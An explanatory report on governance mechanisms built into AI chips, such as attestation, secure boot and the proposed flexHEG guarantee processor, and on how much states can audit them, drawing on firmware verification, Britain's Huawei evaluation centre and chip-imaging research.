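# Who Can Audit AI Chip Governance Hardware, and What That Means for States That Cannot

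## What are governance mechanisms on AI chips, and why does it matter who can check them?

Governance mechanisms on AI chips are functions, in or next to a chip, that report, prove or limit how people use it. One might estimate which country a chip is in. Another might count the calculations used to train a model, or shut the chip down when a licence expires. A few already run in commercial data centres, but many more exist only as designs. For the most ambitious designs, researchers propose publishing all the code and blueprints so that any government, including a rival's, can confirm that the device does what its makers claim. Few states and firms have the people and laboratories to check this. The others have to decide how much to trust a published design they cannot test.

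AI accelerators are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why regulators turn to chips before data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings that draw a lot of power. Exporters can withhold advanced chips, and officials can count calculations to estimate roughly how capable a model may be.

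Ansari lists 20 mechanisms and sorts them by whether they monitor computing, verify a claim about it or enforce a rule on it. Some need no new hardware, since cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Others need new circuits in the chip, such as a counter that nobody can reset. Ansari finds that international treaties would rely most on this last group, which is also the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

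### How one chip starts up and reports its state

When an operator switches on a server in a Kuala Lumpur data centre, the accelerator chip inside first has to load its firmware, the low-level code that runs its own components. The chip usually has more than one piece of firmware, because the parts that handle computing, memory and networking can each have their own.

Manufacturers often store firmware in a memory chip beside the processor, where somebody with physical access could overwrite it. Secure boot guards against this. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the signing key, and uses it to compute a short digital signature for each firmware file it releases. Before running a file, the accelerator checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails and the firmware does not run. Many chips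 also have rollback protection, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old, correctly signed release with a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this protection as a version number in secure memory, with the chip running only firmware that has a higher number.

Secure boot verifies who approved the code but not what the code does, so a harmful update with a valid signature would load like any other. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides which firmware the chip in Kuala Lumpur will accept. The chip's owner cannot install different firmware, even after finding a fault in the original.

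Attestation lets a chip's owner, or someone on another continent, check which firmware the chip is running. It is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its own code. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware and settings, called a measurement, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the hardware. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that this key belongs to a genuine chip. In the version NVIDIA described in May 2026, a program on the server, called the agent, collects the signed measurements and sends them to an NVIDIA service. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

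NVIDIA carries out every step in that chain. It makes the chip, vouches for the key, writes the firmware, produces the reference values and runs the comparison. A pass means that the chip is running what NVIDIA intended, which reassures an owner worried about thieves or a dishonest technician. A government worried about NVIDIA itself, or about the American authorities that can give NVIDIA orders, learns much less from it. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so anyone can see which data leaves the server, but that code is separate from the firmware it reports on.

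Attestation can also help check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area down. An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply can prove that a chip is near Singapore, but a slow one only raises a suspicion that it has left. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* cites an analysis by the think tank CSET, which found that such a system could hardly locate a chip to better than about 20 kilometres, even in the best conditions.

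### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed design for a mechanism that rival states could share is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The idea came from David Dalrymple, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. Two states might both accept limits on AI development if each could be sure the other was complying. An inspector with deep access to both programmes could provide that assurance, but the rivals are unlikely to agree on anyone they would both let in. Petrie and colleagues propose building the inspector's checks into the hardware instead.

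Each accelerator would have a guarantee processor, a small, separate processor between the chip and the outside world. It would have access to all the data and instructions that pass in and out, and could encrypt them and sign statements about them. Guarantee processors in different machines would combine their results, so a developer could prove that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of calculations without revealing the exact number or handing over the model.

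A secure enclosure would surround the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If anybody tried to open it, a detection circuit would erase the secret keys, including the one that signs the device's statements, so the device could no longer prove any claim. Owners and regulators could also choose a harsher setting that blows microscopic fuses and permanently disables the accelerator. The designers keep the detection circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne hold that verifying claims about past use only requires tampering to leave traces, since a state could not open large numbers of devices unnoticed. Promises about future use need the harsher setting, because a state could otherwise break the promise openly and keep the working chips.

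The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size without particular safety measures. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set these rules. On an ordinary accelerator, the manufacturer alone approves new firmware, but with a guarantee processor an update would take effect only if enough parties, named in advance, had authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, and an update could change who approves the next one.

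Petrie and colleagues also suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or else block the chip from operating. The aim is to get security repairs to every device, and the parties could lengthen or shorten the interval. But the group that approves updates could also stop chips in states outside the group by withholding an update.

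According to the proposal, rivals will accept such a device only if it is "fully open source and auditable" and all relevant parties can monitor the supply chain for the guarantee processors and enclosures to their own satisfaction. None of this is close to deployment. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready by 2027, yet estimated that a version built directly into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Add-on parts for existing machines would arrive sooner but be easier to detach. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip counting, including flexHEG, among the mechanisms that need basic research and development.

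### Where things stood in early December 2026

The mechanisms running on chips today are much simpler, and NVIDIA controls them. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. TRT World reported the same month that the software would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays. NVIDIA later made the software generally available as Fleet Intelligence, which supports attestation for the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for the older Hopper.

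The software is no longer optional for everyone. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can verify the identity and location of their hardware when the US Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. NVIDIA said the software covered over 100,000 GPUs. Earlier that month the bureau had begun to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Commercial pressure can make such software compulsory well before a law does. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American firm with a Malaysian hub, who said the firm would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped get its customers approved.

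The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, aims to stop buyers abroad from passing advanced chips on to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. Under the committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether it has been diverted. Software, firmware, hardware and physical measures all qualify, as do periodic inspections of the customer's site, so the department could in principle satisfy the act without modifying the chips.

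In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, NVIDIA's trade body, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

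In early December the act was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet released or voted on the final text.

The interest in treaties has a different source. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has a stake in the request. It says the United States and China might want to prove to each other, for example, that certain chips are only running finished models,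 not training new ones, or that a model in use is the same one that passed agreed tests.

### Two questions that need different answers

The export software and the treaty tools can look alike from outside because both rely on keys inside the chip and signed reports. But the states subject to them want to know different things about each.

For a government such as Malaysia's, with thousands of imported accelerators on its territory and American software reporting on them, the worry is hidden code or circuitry that could copy data or switch off the country's data centres during a dispute. It therefore needs assurance against hidden functions. If a smuggler fools the location check, the loss is mainly Washington's. NVIDIA has itself campaigned against hidden functions, arguing that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" because hackers could also use any hidden entrance (quoted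 in Export Compliance Daily, August 2025). China's cybersecurity regulator was worried enough about backdoors to question the company.

A treaty partner has the opposite problem. If two powers agree to cap the size of training runs and each fits its own chips with the agreed mechanism, each wants to know whether the other can defeat it. This is assurance against circumvention, and it is hard to get because the other side keeps the devices in its own buildings and can work on them in its best laboratories for as many years as it likes. Ansari argues that treaties should require tampering to leave evidence, rather than demand an unbreakable device, and takes the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, as a model.

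In their design goals for flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne list resistance to physical and remote attack separately from the absence of backdoors for surveillance or control, the absence of deliberate flaws, and the ability of third parties to verify the system. But if engineers from one country plant a weakness that only they know about, their government can cheat while every other signatory stays bound. Such a weakness is both a hidden function and a means of circumvention, so a treaty partner cannot ignore hidden functions, especially when the mechanism is on its own chips.

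Checking whether a device can be defeated also takes different evidence from checking whether it has a hidden function. One successful attack shows that a device can be defeated, and a long run of failed attacks by skilled people gives some confidence that it cannot. Lucid Computing, a startup that Amodo describes, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms on racks of NVIDIA servers and publishes the results, including the negative ones. Failed attacks are weak evidence that a device has no hidden function, because such a function may never act until someone sends the right signal. Searching for one means going through the firmware, the circuits, the keys and the update process, and the searcher may still miss something.

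### Documents for everyone, tests for a few

Assurance, in either sense, means justified confidence that a device does what its makers claim and nothing else. A state that has the device's documents still needs audit capacity to get assurance from them. Audit capacity is the people, tools, laboratories and access needed to test claims about firmware, a chip design or its manufacture. A relying state is one that must decide whether to trust a mechanism that it cannot fully check itself. Most states would be relying states for a device like flexHEG, including some that can read firmware well but cannot fully check the silicon.

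Publishing a guarantee processor's source code and circuit plans gives every state the same files, but obtaining the files is only the cheapest step in checking the chip. Somebody then has to read the code closely enough to notice a deliberate flaw disguised as a mistake, and show that the chips in the racks run that code and no other. Checking the chip itself takes expensive equipment and, quite possibly, sampling of finished chips or oversight of the factory. Fewer states can take part at each step.

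Auditing is also ongoing work. If guarantee processors installed new firmware every three months, a state that wanted to judge it for itself would need auditors ready four times a year for as long as the chips stayed in use.

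## What does published firmware let an outsider check, and what does it leave unchecked?

When a manufacturer publishes firmware, it publishes source code, the text its programmers write. A compiler must translate this into a binary file of machine instructions before a chip can run it. The company signs that file, the chip checks the signature and loads it, and a few months later another file replaces it. Most of this happens on the manufacturer's own computers, so a government engineer who has read all the source code still has to find out whether the chips in her country's data centres run firmware built from it.

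*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides an audit into four jobs. Someone has to disclose the design, and others have to verify that the disclosed design is the real one, search it for weaknesses and repair what they find. Publication completes only the first job.

### Reading the source code

Anyone can read published code and look for mistakes or hidden functions, but the work requires experience with low-level programming, and the time it takes depends mostly on the amount of code. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has millions of lines. Programmers have studied it for decades and still found over 1,000 security flaws in recent years, as Baker and colleagues note. A program with a narrower job can be much smaller. Some open-source hypervisors, which keep the users of a shared server apart, expose only tens of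 thousands of lines to attack. A security expert Baker and colleagues interviewed thought one of these hypervisors would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

For small programs, auditors can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that the code does what its specification requires for every possible input. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, published such a proof in 2009. The work is slow, and a proof covers only the properties written into the specification. A guarantee processor's code might also start small and then grow, because flexHEG is meant to let the parties add new rules, and each rule means more code to read.

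Some deliberate flaws look like ordinary design choices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers in which many people suspect the National Security Agency planted a weakness. The whole method was public, but it relied on two fixed values, and whoever chose them could have secretly known a relation between them that made the output predictable. Nobody could tell from the standard alone whether anyone knew it.

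Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states review a design together and make the designers justify every choice, so that any choice without a good justification stands out. They expect that some states would still accept only a new design they had helped create.

### From source code to binary file

Two engineers who compile the same source code often get different binary files. Compilers may record the time or the names of folders, and different versions of a compiler can produce different instructions. These differences are usually harmless, but a harmful one could go unnoticed among them. To make a build reproducible, developers publish the exact versions and settings of their tools and remove anything that varies between runs, so anyone who repeats the build gets the identical file.

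An engineer can check that the published source matches the manufacturer's firmware by compiling the source and comparing a fingerprint of the result with a fingerprint of the manufacturer's file, excluding the signature, which she cannot produce herself. One competent programmer with a good computer could do this for every release. But it only works if the manufacturer has made its builds reproducible, so that the same source always produces the same file, and distributes the firmware unencrypted.

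A match is also reliable evidence only if nobody has tampered with the compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone reading the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler built with the altered one would still plant the password.

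Reproducible builds don't protect against a corrupted compiler if every engineer uses the same one, because they all get the same corrupted file with the same fingerprint.

Diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler described most fully in a 2009 dissertation, tests whether a compiler matches its source code. Suppose an auditor doubts compiler A but has its source code and an unrelated compiler, B. She compiles A's source with B, which gives her a second copy of A. This copy should behave like the original, although its instructions differ because B generated them. She then uses the second copy to compile A's source again. Two copies that both match the source should give the same output for the same input, so if A's makers originally built it with itself, the new file should match the original A bit for bit. A mismatch needs an explanation. A match means that A corresponds to its source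 unless B contains the same backdoor, and she can repeat the test with other compilers to make that less likely. The test requires someone who understands compilers but no special equipment.

### Matching the file to the chip

Once the engineer trusts the file, she can check the chip. To judge an attestation report, she needs a known-good value, called a reference measurement, which NVIDIA supplies for its own chips. With published source code and a reproducible build, an outsider could calculate that value without relying on the manufacturer's list.

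That is harder when a measurement also covers private material, such as the code a rival state runs on its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could produce the reference value together by simulating a correct start-up on a system that processes the data without revealing it to the inspectors. They acknowledge that both sides would first need other reasons to trust that system.

A more basic weakness is that the chip itself reports which firmware it is running, so malicious firmware could return the fingerprint of the clean version. Some of the first code to run is often stored in boot ROM, which the factory writes once and nobody can change electronically. To check that code independently, inspectors may have to open the chip and scan the memory. Baker and colleagues would ideally limit the scan to the code that starts first. Even without a scan, they expect attestation to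 catch less sophisticated tampering.

A correct report at start-up also gives an inspector little evidence of what the chip is doing a week later. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check the chip's later activity. For example, inspectors could send queries at random times and require a fast answer, or the chip could have a counter that advances whenever it runs without properly signed firmware.

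The chip's owner can attack secure boot. In a common method described by Petrie and Aarne, the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature. On a chip without protection, the check can wrongly pass. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have all had secure boot failures, according to Baker and colleagues. This weakness matters more to a treaty partner than to a state worried about hidden functions in its own chips.

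### Why the signing key matters more than the source

Publishing a chip's firmware source does not limit the signing key holder's power to replace that firmware. Suppose auditors finish checking version 12 in March and find nothing wrong. In April the manufacturer signs version 13, which adds a new function and has no published source. Every chip will accept it because the signature is valid, and rollback protection may then stop the owner from going back to version 12. Attestation would reveal the change, but only to someone who was looking, and possibly after the new code had taken effect.

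Baker and colleagues raise two problems with keys when one side does not trust the chip's designer. The first is that if the designer or the factory creates the private key that the chip uses to sign attestations and keeps a copy, it could later forge a clean report without the chip. The parties therefore need a way of generating keys that they all trust. The second problem is that the designer usually has the authority to sign updates. Baker and colleagues think the parties would need secure key revocation, a way to cancel a key so that its signatures no longer count. Revocation is common in cryptographic systems and keeps a stolen key from being a permanent weakness, but a state gains little from it if the designer controls it.

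The flexHEG proposal instead divides this authority by requiring signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties. Petrie and Aarne's sample code shows how a device would count them. It computes a fingerprint of the new firmware and goes through the signatures that came with it, ignoring any from an unlisted party and any second signature from the same party. It checks the others against the parties' public keys and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid ones.

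If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, any *k* of them can force one through and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. With five parties and *k* = 3, any three can install new code on everyone's chips over the objections of the other two. With *k* = 5, nobody can impose an update on anyone else, but a single party can block every update, including an urgent repair. Petrie and Aarne might ask for a supermajority to replace the whole system, for example, but fewer signatures to adjust a number within an agreed range.

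They also consider a fallback version of the rules that no later vote could revoke, to protect users from an oppressive update. If the fallback had a flaw, the approvers could not fix it without the users' cooperation. Secret updates are also hard to rule out. A party can prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it has never signed a second, hidden version would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

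A *k*-of-*n* rule is much safer than one company's signature, but it does not replace auditing. The code that counts the signatures is itself firmware, so somebody has to check it and the list of public keys. The device can verify that *k* parties signed an update, but not whether any of them read it. A state that cannot audit the code could hold one of the keys but would have to guess whether an update was safe to sign. A state that is not on the list would have no vote.

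### The hardware design under the code

Correct firmware can still give false results if the circuits it runs on contain a hidden function. Designers describe circuits in a hardware description language, which looks much like source code. If they publish the description, chip engineers can read it, simulate the circuits and apply formal verification. Software converts the description into a list of components and connections, then converts that list into a layout, the pattern that the factory prints on the silicon.

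Outsiders can repeat a reproducible build, but they would struggle to repeat the conversion of a chip design into a physical layout. Baker and colleagues point out that the tools may produce a different layout each time and that designing a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once. If the parties do not trust the designer, they have to verify both that the finished chip matches the claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. Publishing the design mainly helps with the search for backdoors. Matching it to the finished chip takes physical imaging or oversight of the factory. A designer could also misstate a chip's speed, which would undermine any rule that depends on counting calculations. Inspectors could check the speed roughly by comparing the new chip with a familiar one.

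OpenTitan is one example of how much of a security chip companies are willing to publish. Google announced this design for a complete small security chip in 2019, and the non-profit lowRISC manages it. Its developers publish the circuit description, firmware, tests and documentation, but not everything a factory needs, because the foundry's component libraries and some memory and analogue parts belong to suppliers. An outsider can therefore study how the chip should work but cannot recreate its exact layout. The project's engineers review each other's changes in public, and academic researchers have tested the circuits with automated attacks and simulated faults, sometimes together with those engineers.

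In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, a block that companies build into larger processors to measure firmware and sign attestations. Its circuit description and firmware are public, but the rest of the processor's design, including the connections between Caliptra and the parts it measures, usually is not. Baker and colleagues raise this problem about open security components in general, since an inspector would have to confirm that the component does its job in the finished chip and is not a decoy. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group reviewed an early version of Caliptra for Microsoft.

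Aarne and Petrie think that parts of both projects might be used directly in an open flexHEG design. They note that such projects usually have limited resources, which governments and philanthropists could easily increase. The other flexHEG paper estimates that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. That work would cost little compared with a large data centre. Independent review may be harder to arrange. These reviewers worked for or with the companies behind the designs, and a government that distrusts those companies would want its own reviewers.

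### Britain's experience with Huawei's source code

The fullest test of source access so far took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened the centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risks of using Huawei equipment in national networks. Huawei owned the centre, while the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), led the government's side of the technical work. The centre's staff had to pass the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

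An Oversight Board has supervised the centre since 2014, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Every year the board hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check that the centre worked independently of Huawei's headquarters.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, up from a low of 34 earlier in the year. The board expected hiring to remain difficult because too few people had the skills. The staff evaluated 42 products and four larger network deployments that year. The products were so large and complicated that the analysts depended on software tools to scan them. The NCSC rated the team as world-class.

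Even so, they took years to establish that the code they were reading was the code in British networks. The centre first tried to match the two in 2011 and failed, because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending source code only for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code and its build tools in December 2016 and appears to have supplied the full code since 2017. The NCSC wanted all Huawei products in the UK to have "repeatable builds", Capacity Media reported. The centre had confirmed a match for one product by 2018 and for eight product builds by the end of 2019. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still producing the matches as a special project for Britain, not as part of its normal software development.

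In 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not use other countries' analysis.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's verdicts became less favourable over the decade. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 it could give "only limited assurance" of this, according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. The board gave limited assurance again in 2019 and 2020. Li and Soo reported in 2019 that it had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects.

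The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found "no overall improvement" in Huawei's engineering during 2020, although Huawei had fixed many individual faults and again supplied eight matching builds. The report did not repeat the "limited assurance" wording. The NCSC expected to offer better assurance in future if a new telecoms security law worked as intended.

The favourable 2016 verdict came before Huawei had supplied its full source code. Once they had more of the code, the analysts kept finding basic faults. In 2019 they found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and businesses to the network. When Huawei repaired these, it added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering.

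With access to the source code, the British learned a great deal about its quality, enough to demand specific repairs. They were less certain about hidden functions. The NCSC wrote only that it did not believe the Chinese state was responsible for the defects. Anyone who knew about the flaws and had access to the network might have been able to exploit them, whether or not they were deliberate.

The centre's work also depended on US policy. After the United States put Huawei under trade restrictions in 2019, some of the centre's testing equipment arrived late or not at all, and Huawei began replacing American components with others that the analysts had not examined. The NCSC concluded that the centre would need to do much more hardware analysis. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because newer American rules meant it might not be able to give sufficient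 assurance about them. That November, Huawei moved the centre into a separate company outside the restrictions because this was the only way to keep it running.

A guarantee processor ought to be much easier to audit than a national phone network. It would have one design and far less code, and its developers could make the builds reproducible from the start. But the British had advantages that a relying state might lack, including a manufacturer that wanted to keep its customers, a strong intelligence agency and about ten years to practise.

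### What an outsider can check at each step

| Step | What publication makes checkable | Skills and tools | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the text contains mistakes or hidden functions | Firmware specialists; formal-verification experts for small programs | That the readers did not miss a flaw disguised as a normal choice |
| Compiler | Whether the compiler matches its own source | Someone who understands compilers; an unrelated second compiler | That the second compiler does not contain the same trap |
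| Binary file | Whether the released file comes from the published source | One competent programmer, if the build is reproducible and the file unencrypted | The compiler and other build tools |
| Signature | Whether the key holder approved this file | The public key and standard software | That the holder protects the key and signs only published code |
| Code on the device | Whether the reported measurement matches a reference value that the outsider calculated | Access to attestation reports; a laboratory to read the boot memory | The first code to run, the chip's private key and the secure boot circuits |
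| Later updates | Each new release, if the makers publish its source | The same team, for as long as the chip is in use | Whoever can approve or withhold an update |
| Hardware design | Whether the published circuits contain flaws or hidden functions | Chip engineers with simulation and verification software | The unpublished parts, the layout tools and the factory |

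## Can anyone show that a finished chip matches its published design?

Laboratories can photograph the circuits inside a finished chip and compare them with its design, which works well for older kinds of chip. But the highest-resolution methods destroy the chip. A government that ordered such a test would learn about a few chips from the same production line as its own. It would have to infer the state of its own chips from how the sample was chosen and what happened at the factory.

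A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, sit at the bottom. Designers group them into standard cells, ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation, and several layers of metal wiring connect the cells. The layout gives the shape and position of every feature on every layer, so an inspector can compare it with photographs of the chip. OpenTitan publishes a circuit description, which does not show where anything should be. An inspector with only this description would need to work out the circuit from the photographs and then check that it behaves as described.

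### Taking a chip apart

Technicians first remove the package, the protective casing around the silicon. Newer packages may hold several chips under one metal lid, which technicians can mill off. They then strip away the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface and shows details a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Each image covers only a small area, so software has to stitch the images into a map of each layer. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on chip reverse engineering, the best settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip, and bad settings give poor images.

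The software must then decide which patches of grey are wires, which are contacts between layers and which are transistors. Programs that learn from examples do this better than older image-processing methods, but noise, uneven image quality and the complexity of the structures still cause errors, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026). Stripping and photographing even one chip also takes so much time and money that any single organisation would struggle to collect enough images from each generation of chips to train these programs, according to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026).

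The same work could settle a dispute about a chip's speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could scan the circuits to work out how many operations the chip performs per clock cycle, then measure the clock speed separately.

### A blind test on four generations of chips

In 2023 Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos, Steffen Becker and colleagues presented a test of how well the comparison works. Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the layouts. Since they could not alter the finished chips, Moos made small changes to the layouts, which look much like changes in the silicon to someone comparing the two. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

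The searchers took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, lined them up with the layouts and used software to compare the two cell by cell. The chips came from four process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing named by a length in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean smaller, more tightly packed features.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a team found 37 of 40 changes across four chips. They found every change in the 90, 65 and 40 nm chips but missed three subtle ones in the 28 nm chip. Of the more than 1.5 million cells in the four chips, the software also flagged about 500 that nobody had changed.

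One false alarm in 3,000 cells is a good rate, but someone has to check each one. If the rate held, a small security chip with a million cells would produce over 300 false alarms, and a processor with a billion cells over 300,000. Dust causes some of the problems at smaller nodes, since a speck on the 28 nm chip could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect cleaner rooms, microscopes built for photographing chips, and better software to improve detection.

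The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The team photographed only the lowest layers, so the result is weak evidence about changes to the wiring higher up. Moos also lacked a hostile factory's motive to find the alterations that are hardest to see. The newest chip tested was several generations behind the leading AI accelerators, although a guarantee processor could use an older node than the accelerator beside it.

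### X-rays and infrared light

X-ray imaging can show the inside of a chip without stripping its layers. The operator scans the sample from many angles, as in a hospital CT scan, and a computer builds a three-dimensional image. Researchers have applied this to newer nodes than the Bochum team examined, but on a much smaller scale.

In 2024, the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and its partners achieved the sharpest result, imaging a piece of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nm. That is fine enough to study a chip "down to the level of individual transistors", according to *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024). The piece was less than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across, and the team had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. The institute's researchers have also imaged a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution without having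 to cut out an isolated sample, according to the institute's *New X-ray world record*.

Both experiments used the Swiss Light Source, a ring-shaped machine the size of a building. Few machines like it exist, and a state without one would have to send its chip away and trust that the same chip came back.

Smaller X-ray machines are improving quickly, though the tests have been on old chips. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that fits in an ordinary laboratory. It scanned about 1,200 cubic microns of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours with its previous detector. At that rate, scanning one square millimetre of the same six layers would take about three years of continuous work. The team thinks it could have got a comparable image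 in under two hours, which would cut the three years to less than eight months. It also had to thin the sample until only those six layers and a sliver of silicon remained, which destroyed the chip.

The cheapest method uses infrared light, which passes through silicon. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from ordinary digital cameras, lit chips from behind with infrared LEDs and photographed the lowest wiring through the back of the silicon. The chips stayed on their circuit boards and were not damaged. The images are too coarse to show single logic gates, but they show a chip's main blocks, and an inspector can estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns. The method requires the back of the silicon to be exposed, which is common in phones and some larger packages.

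Huang would combine these photographs with self-tests, which the chip runs to check structure too fine for the camera to capture. Extra circuitry might fake the results, but if the test is well designed, that circuitry would have to be large enough to appear in the photographs. Huang expects the method to work best with open designs, because inspectors then know what the photographs should show. Nobody has shown that it would work on a flexHEG device, and inspectors would have to take their photographs before the secure enclosure is sealed, since opening it later would erase the keys.

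| Method | Finest detail | Time and equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping layers and electron microscopy | A few nanometres | Thousands of images per chip; a specialist laboratory | No |
| X-rays at the Swiss Light Source | 4 nm on a tiny piece; 18.9 nm without an isolated sample | A building-sized X-ray source | Not if the operator cuts out a piece |
| Laboratory X-rays (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75–80 nm | About ten hours for 1,200 cubic microns; a custom-built machine | No |
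| Commercial X-ray machines | 300 nm to 1 micron | Available to buy | Yes |
| Infrared through the back | 1–2 microns per pixel | Exposures of several seconds; a modified consumer camera | Yes |

### What no single method can settle

Some alterations to a chip would not change any shape that electron microscopes, X-rays or infrared cameras can detect. Huang concedes this, but thinks careful design could force an attacker to make changes large enough to see. Even a perfect match would not show that the published design can be trusted.

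Electrical tests are quick and cheap enough to run on every chip, but they offer "negligible assurance" against a sophisticated change that leaves normal behaviour intact, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). The paper recommends a middle step, in which a machine measures each device's power use and passes any suspicious ones to people for closer study. Only a very small number would go on to X-rays or delayering.

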